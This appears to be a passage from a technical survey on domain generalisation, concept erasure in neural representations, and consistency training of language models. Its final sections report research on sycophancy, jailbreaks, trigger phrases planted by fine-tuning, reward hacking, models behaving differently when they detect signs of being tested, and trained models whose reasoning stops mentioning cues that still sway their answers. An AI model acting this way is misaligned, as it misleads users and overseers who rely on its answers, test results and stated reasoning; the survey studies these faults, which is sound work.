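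Training on more domains can also help. In *Representation via Representations*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) model the training domains as random draws from a larger collection. For each domain, they take the probability that the adversary recognises an example from it, then add these probabilities up. The sum is 1 if the features match perfectly, and for two domains the best possible adversary raises it to 1 plus the total variation distance between them. The researchers prove that as the number of training domains grows, the sum comes to measure differences across the entire collection. Training then pushes the encoder to drop the peculiarities of every domain in the collection. They also give conditions for good performance in a new domain, including that it not differ too much from the training domains.

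Another fix is to match the features separately within each class, so that positives look alike in both domains and so do negatives. In the example with shares of 50% and 90%, an encoder that outputs only the correct label meets this requirement and makes no errors. The features can still reveal the domain, but only through the label. As with the fire engines, the baseline for a probe is therefore the accuracy of guessing the domain from the label alone, which is 70% when the domains are equally large.

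Conditional matching would also reject the bad encoder in the shifted-intervals counterexample, since positives lie above 1/2 in the source and below it in the target. But checking this requires target labels. Every training domain has labels in domain generalisation, whereas in domain adaptation the designer has to substitute the network's own predictions, which may contain the errors that matching was supposed to correct.

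### Accuracy in unseen domains

By 2020, researchers had reported that dozens of domain generalisation methods improved on ordinary training, but they had tested the methods on different datasets and tuned them in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets. They compared nine methods, including empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training domains and minimises the average loss. Every method used the same networks and, except on the two datasets of handwritten digits, the same augmentations. The experiment required training 45,900 networks.

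The table gives average accuracy in unseen domains for six of the methods. It also gives results for Coloured MNIST, a set of digits in which the relation between colour and label changes between domains. The researchers chose each method's settings using either held-out data from the training domains or data from the test domain.

| Method | All seven, chosen on training domains | All seven, chosen on test domain | Coloured MNIST, chosen on training domains | Coloured MNIST, chosen on test domain |
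|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| Adversary | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Adversary within each class | 66.1% | 68.7% | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

None of the methods beat ERM by a full point on average. Matching within each class was no better than ordinary matching when the researchers chose settings using the training domains. IRM did far better than ERM on Coloured MNIST, the kind of problem it was designed for, but only when the researchers chose its settings using the test domain, which is impossible when that domain is truly unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their version of ERM did so well because of large networks, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and they do not conclude that improving on ERM is impossible.

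Later comparisons have mostly reached the same conclusion. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reviews several, including a 2025 study in which a more carefully tuned version of ERM beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the DomainBed result with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. In *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), several methods performed about equally well when given the same features from an ERM-trained network.

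One method's small lead over another may disappear when the experiments are repeated. In earlier published results on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from different locations, CORAL scored 47.6% and ERM 46.1%. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods and reported 41.6% for CORAL and 49.0% for ERM. On OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in different visual styles, CORAL's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2.

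Some evidence points the other way. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) found that adversarial training was consistently the best of the domain-invariance methods it tested, although performance varied with the dataset and the kind of shift. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports mixed effects for language models, and its best models for detecting rumours did not use an adversary.

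The results may be disappointing because a penalty for differences between domains competes with the main task. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that this raises training error and so hurts accuracy in both old and new domains. It proposes reducing the penalized differences only as far as possible without raising training error. Another possibility is that the same input sometimes needs different labels in different domains, which a network cannot provide if it has discarded information about the domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* recommends using that information to adapt the predictions.

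### Reading the domain after training

DomainBed's accuracies do not show whether any method removed domain information from the features. Sevetlidis illustrates this with PACS and OfficeHome, two of the DomainBed datasets, by adding the domain label to the features as a coordinate that the classifier ignores, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) therefore proposes measuring separately how well a classifier can use the features to distinguish the training domains from one another, the training domains from the test domain, and the domains within each class. Features that differ between training domains can still support accurate predictions in a new domain, as long as the label classifier doesn't rely on those differences. Predictions can also fail in a new domain that looks different, even if the features are the same across the training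 domains.

Such measurements are still not routine. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that medical imaging papers often claim invariance to hospitals or scanners without measuring leakage. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* attributes the leakage remaining after its adversarial training to the limited capacity of adversaries and to correlations between the domain and the quantity being predicted. These correlations create the same trade-off as in the label-share example, so a stronger adversary would not remove the leakage they cause without making the model less accurate.

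*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that adding a small adversarially trained network to existing pathology encoders suppressed the hospital signal while largely preserving information about disease.

The choice of probe has little effect on these results, at least in some medical data. *HypCBC* (2026) found that two-layer networks predicted the domain only slightly better than linear probes did, both for a collection of skin photographs and for tissue slides from several hospitals. With either type of probe, compressing the features into fewer dimensions made the domain harder to predict.

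*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of removal and usefulness, using stomach tissue slides. The researchers left the encoder unchanged and adjusted the vectors it produced. They first subtracted each hospital's average vector, then tried two stronger corrections, CORAL and whitening, which also equalise the hospitals' covariances. After each correction, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier to identify the hospital. Always guessing the most common hospital would have been right 52% of the time.

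| Correction | Accuracy at identifying the hospital | Score on the diagnostic task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | – |
| Subtracting averages | 70.9% | 0.827 |
| CORAL | 58.7% | 0.814 |
| Whitening | 57.0% | 0.825 |

Subtracting the averages reduced the linear MMD between hospitals from 35.96 to 0.54. This drop was inevitable because linear MMD compares only averages. The classifier could still identify the hospital far more often than the baseline. The stronger corrections removed most of the remaining hospital signal but did not improve the diagnostic score. The researchers conclude that the differences in covariance identified the hospital but were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

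## Erasing a concept with a linear projection

Concept erasure uses a formula to remove an attribute, which researchers in this area call a concept, from a network's representations. The network itself doesn't change, just as in the stomach tissue study, where researchers subtracted each hospital's average from the vectors a trained encoder had produced. With a formula, one can prove that attackers of a specified kind cannot recover the concept, whereas adversarial training leaves open what a new attacker will find.

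### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a concept with two values, it works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors x. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove the part of every x that lies along w:

x ← x − w (w·x)/‖w‖²

Now w·x = 0 for every input, so the classifier gives the same answer each time.

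3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than guessing the more common value.

One round is seldom enough. Suppose that the average vectors of the two groups differ by (1, 1), and that the second coordinate has twice as much independent noise as the first. The best linear classifier gives the noisier coordinate half the weight, so w = (2, 1). Projecting along w shrinks the difference between the averages to (−0.2, 0.4), and a second round removes the rest but leaves no dimensions. Projecting along (1, 1) instead would have made the averages equal in one step and kept one dimension. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one projection of word vectors along the difference between averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words'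 nearest neighbours less.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors, using words with strong male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel did no better than chance, so testing with that classifier alone would have wrongly suggested that the vectors no longer contained gender information.

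### What linear guardedness guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated training with a single formula. They say that a representation X linearly guards a concept Z if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the log loss of logistic regression. They prove that this is equivalent to each of two simpler conditions:

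E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every value j of the concept

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = 0 for every coordinate i and value j

where Zⱼ is 1 if the concept has the value j and 0 otherwise.

Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss from always giving its average prediction for that class. For a linear predictor, that average is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, the average prediction is the same constant for every class, so the predictor cannot beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant guess lowers its log loss. The covariance condition follows because Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) equals P(Z = j) times the difference between coordinate i's mean in class j and its overall mean.

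Subtracting each hospital's average from its slides makes the class means equal, so by this theorem it guards the hospital's identity against every linear predictor. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not linear, could often still identify the hospital.

That subtraction requires knowing which hospital each slide came from. LEACE needs labels only to fit the formula, and can then edit unlabelled vectors:

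r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall mean from x. W then whitens the result, mixing and rescaling the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. P keeps only the part that lies in directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Finally, the formula subtracts this result from x. For a concept with two values, P keeps at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

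A linear edit guards the concept if and only if it maps the differences between class means to zero. Whitening turns x into uncorrelated components. Each coordinate of x is a weighted sum of these components, so the squared errors from changing them add up. The edit has to remove the components that are correlated with the concept, and changing any others would only add error. LEACE removes only the correlated components, so it has the smallest mean squared change of all linear edits (with an added constant) that guard the concept, however the coordinates are weighted.

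For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₁ + z, where x₁ and the concept z are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting the second coordinate to zero erases the concept with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE uses the first coordinate to replace the second with x₁, which also erases the concept but with a mean squared change of only 1.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the vectors that BERT produces for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

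### Four points that linear erasure leaves unchanged

Suppose a representation takes the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and the concept is true when the two signs agree. The true points and the false points each average to (0, 0), so the representation's covariance with the concept is zero. P is therefore zero, and LEACE changes nothing. The layer that holds b and b·k in the first section has these same points, with colour as the concept. As in that layer, logistic regression does no better than a constant guess, but a probe that can compute x₁x₂ predicts the concept perfectly.

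Linear probes are at chance here only when measured by convex losses. A rule that answers "true" when x₁ + x₂ is above 1 gets three of the four points right. *Null It Out* defined guardedness by accuracy, and by that definition these points do not guard the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly warns that AUC, which measures ranking, can be above chance. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for one class, and for the other is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but a random member of the first class outscores a random member of the second 75% of the time.

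Even a linear classifier can leak the concept if it has more than two classes. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell show this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) with clusters of points in the four quadrants, where the concept is whether a point's two coordinates have the same sign. Suppose a classifier has one class per quadrant, with weights (3, 3), (−3, 3), (−3, −3) and (3, −3). At the point (1, 1), its scores are 6, 0, −6 and 0, which the softmax function turns into a probability of 99.5% for the correct quadrant. A second linear classifier that receives only the predicted quadrant can then predict whether the signs agree. The concept leaks because softmax and the choice of the top class are nonlinear.

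They also prove that a two-class classifier cannot leak a guarded concept, but only for simplified models whose probabilities take one of two fixed values. That restriction matters because, on the four points, the answers of the two-class linear classifier x₁ + x₂ > 1 contain 0.31 bits about the concept.

In an experiment on biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors with a linear projection, then trained softmax classifiers to reveal it. Four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost completely. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed far less. A language model's output layer is also a softmax classifier, with a class for every word-piece in its vocabulary, so having linear weights does not prevent it from revealing a linearly erased concept.

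### Guarding against nonlinear probes

Kernel methods apply linear techniques to a large set of functions of the coordinates. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2, this set includes x₁x₂, so the concept in the four-point example becomes linear. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) erased gender from GloVe in the spaces defined by several kernels, then trained a network to turn the results back into ordinary word vectors.

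Erasing gender with a polynomial kernel lowered the score of a classifier with the same kernel and settings from over 99% to an average of 59%. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still scored 98%, and a network with one hidden layer scored 97%, whichever kernel was used for the erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* explains that this kind of erasure blocks only linear predictors inside one kernel space, so other predictors can still use nonlinear patterns in that space. The erasure would make the representation independent of the concept only if the features in that space were roughly Gaussian.

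In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still considered the nonlinear problem largely open. They learn a projection that matches the groups' whole distributions. Obliviator instead trains a series of encoders to minimise a kernel measure of dependence that, for suitable kernels, is zero only when the representation and the concept are independent. On three text datasets, the best of several nonlinear probes scored about chance after Obliviator, compared with 8 to 14 points above chance after the strongest earlier methods. Accuracy on the main task fell more when race and sentiment were correlated in the data used for erasure.

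*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce a vector z that is independent of the concept c, and a decoder to reconstruct x from z and c together. As with the penalty of Moyer and colleagues, the decoder already receives the concept, so storing it in z wouldn't improve the reconstruction. On the four points, with c equal to +1 or −1, z = x₁ is a perfect solution because it contains no information about the concept and the decoder can recover the second coordinate as c·x₁.

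Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is exact and z is independent of the concept c, then z keeps all the information in x except the concept. On BERT's vectors for biographies, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74% while gender probes scored about 56%, which is near chance. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's best profession accuracy was 61%. With vectors from a small Llama model, however, gender probes reached about 63%. The proof applies to an ideal solution that training may not reach, so the evidence that gender information has been removed still comes from probes.

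Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

### Concepts correlated with the task

The proof by Simai and colleagues also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, which is not true of gender and profession. Suppose that a representation has one coordinate m for profession (+1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons) and another, p, for gender (+1 for women, −1 for men). All four values are equally common in their own coordinate, and m equals p for 90% of people. The LEACE formula then becomes

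r(m, p) = (m − 0.8p, 0)

The projection removes the gender coordinate, but the profession coordinate is now 0.2 for female nurses, 1.8 for male nurses, −1.8 for female surgeons and −0.2 for male surgeons. Women and men both average zero, as the theorem requires. But a nonlinear probe can predict gender perfectly from this number, and a linear probe can do the same among nurses alone. If the designer had just deleted the gender coordinate, the best guess of gender from profession would have been right only 90% of the time.

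*Null It Out* had warned that gender can be guarded across a whole dataset but not among the nurses in it. In its classification experiments, it therefore trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise guards the concept within each class of the task. It also describes SPLINCE, a method that guards the concept while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label.

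In the LEACE experiment on biographies, the classifier recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, and erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. Leakage within professions may explain this increase.

Methods that find the concept with a trained probe can do more damage. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may give weight to task features even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. This happens if the task features help separate the examples closest to the probe's boundary, because using them widens the margin.

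Suppose a gender probe has a weight of 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender. Two people both have a profession score of 1, but their gender scores are 2 and −2. Projecting out the probe's direction changes their profession scores to −0.32 and 1.6. A classifier that used only the profession score treated the two people alike before the projection, but now puts them in different professions.

Kumar and colleagues ran INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. A good method should leave such classifiers unharmed. In one test, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever the concept was correlated with the right answer, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the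 concept was sentence length. By the time accuracy began to drop, the classifier had become more sensitive to length than before the erasure.

### Later layers and other positions

Erasing a concept from one layer with a linear projection does not guarantee that a linear probe will fail at the next layer, which is usually nonlinear. On the four points, |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| is 2 when the concept is true and −2 when it is false. Four ReLU units are enough to compute this, so a linear probe could read the concept from the next layer.

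Language models can also recover an erased concept from places the edit did not reach. A transformer has a separate vector for each word-piece in the text, and its attention layers copy information between them. If someone erases gender from the last vector only, a later layer can retrieve it from the vector for "she". Each layer also adds its output to a running total, so an edit to a layer's input leaves the concept in the total. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because later layers do not depend on the edited vector alone. In the experiment on hospital notes, adversarial training hid recorded race at the last position, but a probe could still predict it from the average over the whole prompt.

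Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the formula for the first layer, apply it, compute the next layer's activations from the edited vectors, and repeat. Each edit changes the activations in later layers, so formulas fitted to the unedited model could fail.

They scrubbed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from two families of language models. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method with the same linear guarantee, but it does not minimise the size of the edit.

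| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Guessing from word-piece frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. But LEACE and SAL remove the same linear information, and SAL raised the loss in these models by at least one bit more than LEACE did, so much of SAL's effect must be damage to other features. LEACE probably causes some damage too, because after scrubbing, the largest Pythia model predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies and therefore no information about parts of speech in the context.

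The researchers scrubbed these models after training. Belrose and colleagues suggest building scrubbing into training, but do not know whether a network would then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

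## Training language models to ignore cues in the prompt

Consistency training changes a model's weights so that it gives the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue in the prompt, whereas concept erasure edits the activations of a trained model. The cue is typically a sentence such as "I believe the answer is B", added to a multiple-choice question. The sentence gives no evidence for B, but models often show what researchers call sycophancy and switch to B, even when they answer correctly without the cue.

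A language model may follow a cue even when the cue includes an explicit disclaimer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, a cue that began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. The model chose that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without a cue.

A designer who wants a model to check people's work has good reason to remove this influence. But users are sometimes right, and a model that can't answer a question alone may do better by following them. Ideally, training would teach the model to resist wrong cues and still benefit from correct ones.

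### Four places to enforce consistency

Each training example pairs a clean prompt x with a cued prompt x_c, much as augmentation pairs two views of a photograph. But here the model's behaviour on the clean prompt is usually a fixed target, and training moves its behaviour on the cued prompt towards that target.

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which acts on the output tokens, the word-pieces that the model writes. The original model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer y to the cued prompt:

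L_BCT = −log p_θ(y | x_c)

Training a model to ignore a cue does not require correct answers. If the model makes a mistake without the cue, it learns to make the same mistake when the cue is present.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, moved the target inside the model. Their activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the average over layers ℓ and positions t of

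‖h_ℓ,t(x_c) − h⁰_ℓ,t(x)‖²

where h is an activation vector of the model in training and h⁰ is the original model's. The loss covers only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share, because training became unstable when it covered every position. The researchers had first checked that matching activations could work at all, by copying clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed cued prompts. It then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer gave only 65%.

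*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces attention consistency training (AttCT), which acts on attention patterns. Each attention head computes a token's new vector from the tokens up to that point, using weights that add up to 1. AttCT penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the weights with the cue and the weights without it. This constrains which tokens a head uses, but does not directly constrain what information it copies from them.

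Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) acts on how often the model gives a certain kind of answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to each prompt and give response i to the cued prompt the reward

rᵢ = −(p − p_ref)(Tᵢ − p)

Here Tᵢ is 1 if the response gives the cued letter and 0 otherwise, p is the share of responses that give that letter when the prompt contains the cue, and p_ref is the share when it doesn't. If p is 40% and p_ref is 5%, a response with the cued letter earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with higher rewards more likely until the two shares match.

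### What the original experiments found

In experiments by Irpan and colleagues, BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally. BCT was much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to make the model comply. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. However, the BCT model answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful (75.5%, compared with 88.3%).

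They also tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT moved the activations for clean and cued prompts further apart, and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. So a model's answers can become more consistent while its representations become less consistent, although this evidence comes from the training curves of one model.

Gautam and colleagues found that AttCT reduced sycophancy substantially more than BCT on average across five models, but BCT did better in other settings. BCT completely stopped attacks that write the first words of a harmful reply for the model. The internal methods' losses were degenerate there, probably because the prompt before those words is identical in both versions, which leaves nothing to match. BCT also nearly eliminated the distressed-sounding replies that Gemma 3 27B gives after repeated rejection, while the internal methods made them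 more common.

Imran and colleagues examined whether models still mention a cue that influences their answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on one type of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on six types. BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the other five types, RMCT matched BCT for Llama and beat it for GPT-OSS.

They then looked only at questions on which the cue had changed the answer. After BCT, the models' written reasoning mentioned the cue much less often, although the cue was still affecting the answer. BCT trains models to match a response to a prompt without a cue, so it penalises any mention of one. RMCT rewards only the final choice and mostly preserved such mentions, though GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. RMCT needed more computation because it sampled 256 responses to each question, although it used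 only 64 questions where BCT used 2,048.

### The same data for all four methods

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each of the four methods, using the same 1,213 questions. Every training cue suggested an answer and came before the question. The researchers wrote down predictions before each planned experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them.

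The table shows how often a wrong cue changed an answer that was correct without it. The "other cues" are five types that were not in the training data, such as an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model or an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
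| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods weakened the trained cue, but the effect carried over only partly to other cues. RMCT's figures for Gemma look better than they should, because that model answered D on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that favours D will seem to resist cues that name other letters. After a correction for this preference, RMCT did about as well as BCT on the other cues for Gemma, and still did clearly better for Llama.

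The rankings are tentative because the methods differ in which weights they adjust and how many updates they make. The models also had to answer with a single letter, although BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering.

### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

To test whether training affected correct and wrong cues differently, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue and added a cue naming either the correct option or a different wrong one. With ACT, the rate at which Gemma followed cues fell from 66% to 9% for correct cues and from 58% to 4% for wrong ones. With RMCT, Llama's rate fell from 58% to 5% for correct cues and from 56% to 5% for wrong ones. Across all methods and both models, the drop for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

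This comparison was exploratory, but the researchers had predicted that every method would make correct cues less effective in every training run, and that prediction held.

The training objectives explain much of this. A model that ignores the cue minimises all four losses, whether or not the cue is right. The training data provide little incentive to use the cue, since 80% of the cues named a wrong option. Even when a cue was right, BCT's target often contradicted it (in 144 of 239 cases for Gemma), because the target was the model's own answer without the cue.

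Directly reducing a model's attention to the cue also removes much of the benefit of correct cues. *Many Biases, One Circuit* multiplied Gemma-2-2B's attention to the cue by 0.1, without any training. This removed 75% of the errors that wrong cues had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added. In a smaller test on Llama, the figures were 85% and 60%.

### Moving the cue

Gupta and colleagues also placed cues at four points in the prompt, using 400 new questions and six wordings. The table shows the share of wrong-cue following that each method removed at each point. A negative number means the model followed wrong cues more often than before training.

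| Model and method | Before question | Before options | After options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

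ACT and AttCT removed more than 90% of cue following at the trained position but less than 10% at the end of the prompt. Only RMCT on Llama worked reasonably well at every position. Gemma's preference for D again inflates RMCT's results. Under a stricter count that corrects for this preference, RMCT removed only 18% of cue following after the options and 10% at the end of the prompt.

Among cues of similar original strength, ACT on Llama removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. The difference is therefore not explained by later cues being stronger on average. Before the options, cues with new wording lost about as much influence as cues with familiar wording.

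A possible explanation is that these models process text from left to right, so a cue can alter the vectors for the question's words only if it comes before them. Models trained with ACT or AttCT may mainly have learned to undo these changes, which would not help when the cue comes last. Gupta and colleagues did not test this directly.

### Attempts to make BCT selective

If the targets cause the lack of selectivity, better targets might fix it. Gupta and colleagues tried two. The first, Bayes-BCT, treats the cue as evidence that is right with probability r. Suppose that a question has four options, r is 0.8, and the model gives B a probability of 10% without a cue. After a cue for B, the probability becomes

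(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2/3) ≈ 57%

and training samples its target from the revised probabilities. With r = 0.8, this trusts the cues far too much, since only about 20% of the training cues were right.

The second version uses the correct answers. It keeps the model's own answer as the target if that answer is right, replaces it with the correct answer if the model is wrong and the cue is right, and drops all other examples.

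A third version, response-only BCT, computes the loss only on the response, whereas the standard version here also trains the model to predict the prompt. It also leaves out the general instruction data that the standard version mixes in. This version was not meant to add selectivity. The table gives results for Gemma in percentage points, averaged over the wordings and positions.

| Version of BCT | Fall in following wrong cues | Fall in following correct cues |
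|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| Targets that use the correct answer | 22.9 | 24.3 |
| Response-only | 56.5 | 65.2 |

The researchers counted a version as selective if the second fall was at most half the first, and none came close. The two new kinds of target mostly weakened the whole effect, and they weren't selective on Llama either.

Generalization across cue positions was easier to improve. Training BCT on cues at all four positions, as in Chua and colleagues' original recipe, made it also work at the end of the prompt on both models, but halved its effect on cues before the question on Llama. Response-only BCT removed 85% of Gemma's cue following at the end of the prompt, although all its training cues came first.

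As a control for BCT, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same answers with no cues in the prompts. On Gemma, this reduced following of the trained cue by two thirds as much as BCT did. Much of BCT's benefit on Gemma therefore did not come from pairing clean and cued prompts. On Llama, the control increased cue following.

Training a model to ignore cues selectively may require rewarding correct answers instead of consistent ones. Gupta and colleagues point to *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with cues that were right half of the time. The trained models maintained their performance when the cue was correct.

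### When the model's own answers are the problem

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data to ensure this. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models a fault before consistency training. To create sycophantic models, for example, they fine-tuned models to confirm users' correct solutions to arithmetic problems, then selected the models that also confirmed wrong solutions.

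ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points, which was not statistically significant. But ACT lowered the rate of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring, by 55.2 points, and BCT lowered it by 48.5.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces behaviour that is already stable and suppresses behaviour that varies. Their sycophantic models gave similar validation and praise each time, while reward hacking took many forms. They also say that the sycophantic models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, so training copied the sycophancy. This second explanation applies less obviously to their example of a clean prompt, a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 that includes no answer from the user for the model to agree with.

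The danger seems smaller for models that have already had ordinary safety training. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

### Signs of being tested

Signs that a prompt belongs to a test can also be cues. If a model behaves better when it detects them, its test results will be misleading, so a developer may want it to behave the same with and without them. None of the experiments above trained a model to ignore such signs.

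The closest experiment is by Gautam and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on harmful data together with a particular phrase, so that the models misbehaved when the phrase appeared in their instructions. BCT then reduced misbehaviour to near zero when the phrase was present, and paraphrases of it also became less effective at triggering misbehaviour.

Signs of testing would be harder to handle, because nobody inserts them deliberately and they may not be confined to one phrase. Imran and colleagues point out that models can pick up information spread across a whole text. BCT, ACT and AttCT all need a version of each prompt without the cue, which may not exist. RMCT needs only a set of related prompts and a way to recognise the behaviour.

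The choice of reference would also matter. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of cases that look like tests and 10% of other cases. If the other cases are the reference, RMCT raises the rate on test-like cases to 10%, which makes the model consistent but worse. RMCT can instead use the lowest rate in the set as the target, which would be 2% here. Given the results on suggested answers, a model trained with BCT might also stop mentioning signs of testing while they still affected its behaviour.

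### The attention heads that carry the cue

Consistency training could make a cue less effective by destroying the path from the cue to the answer or by only weakening it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* had already located part of this path. The researchers ran a model on a cued prompt and patched chosen attention heads, replacing each head's output, at the position where the answer begins, with its output on the clean prompt. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes that four types of cue had caused. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

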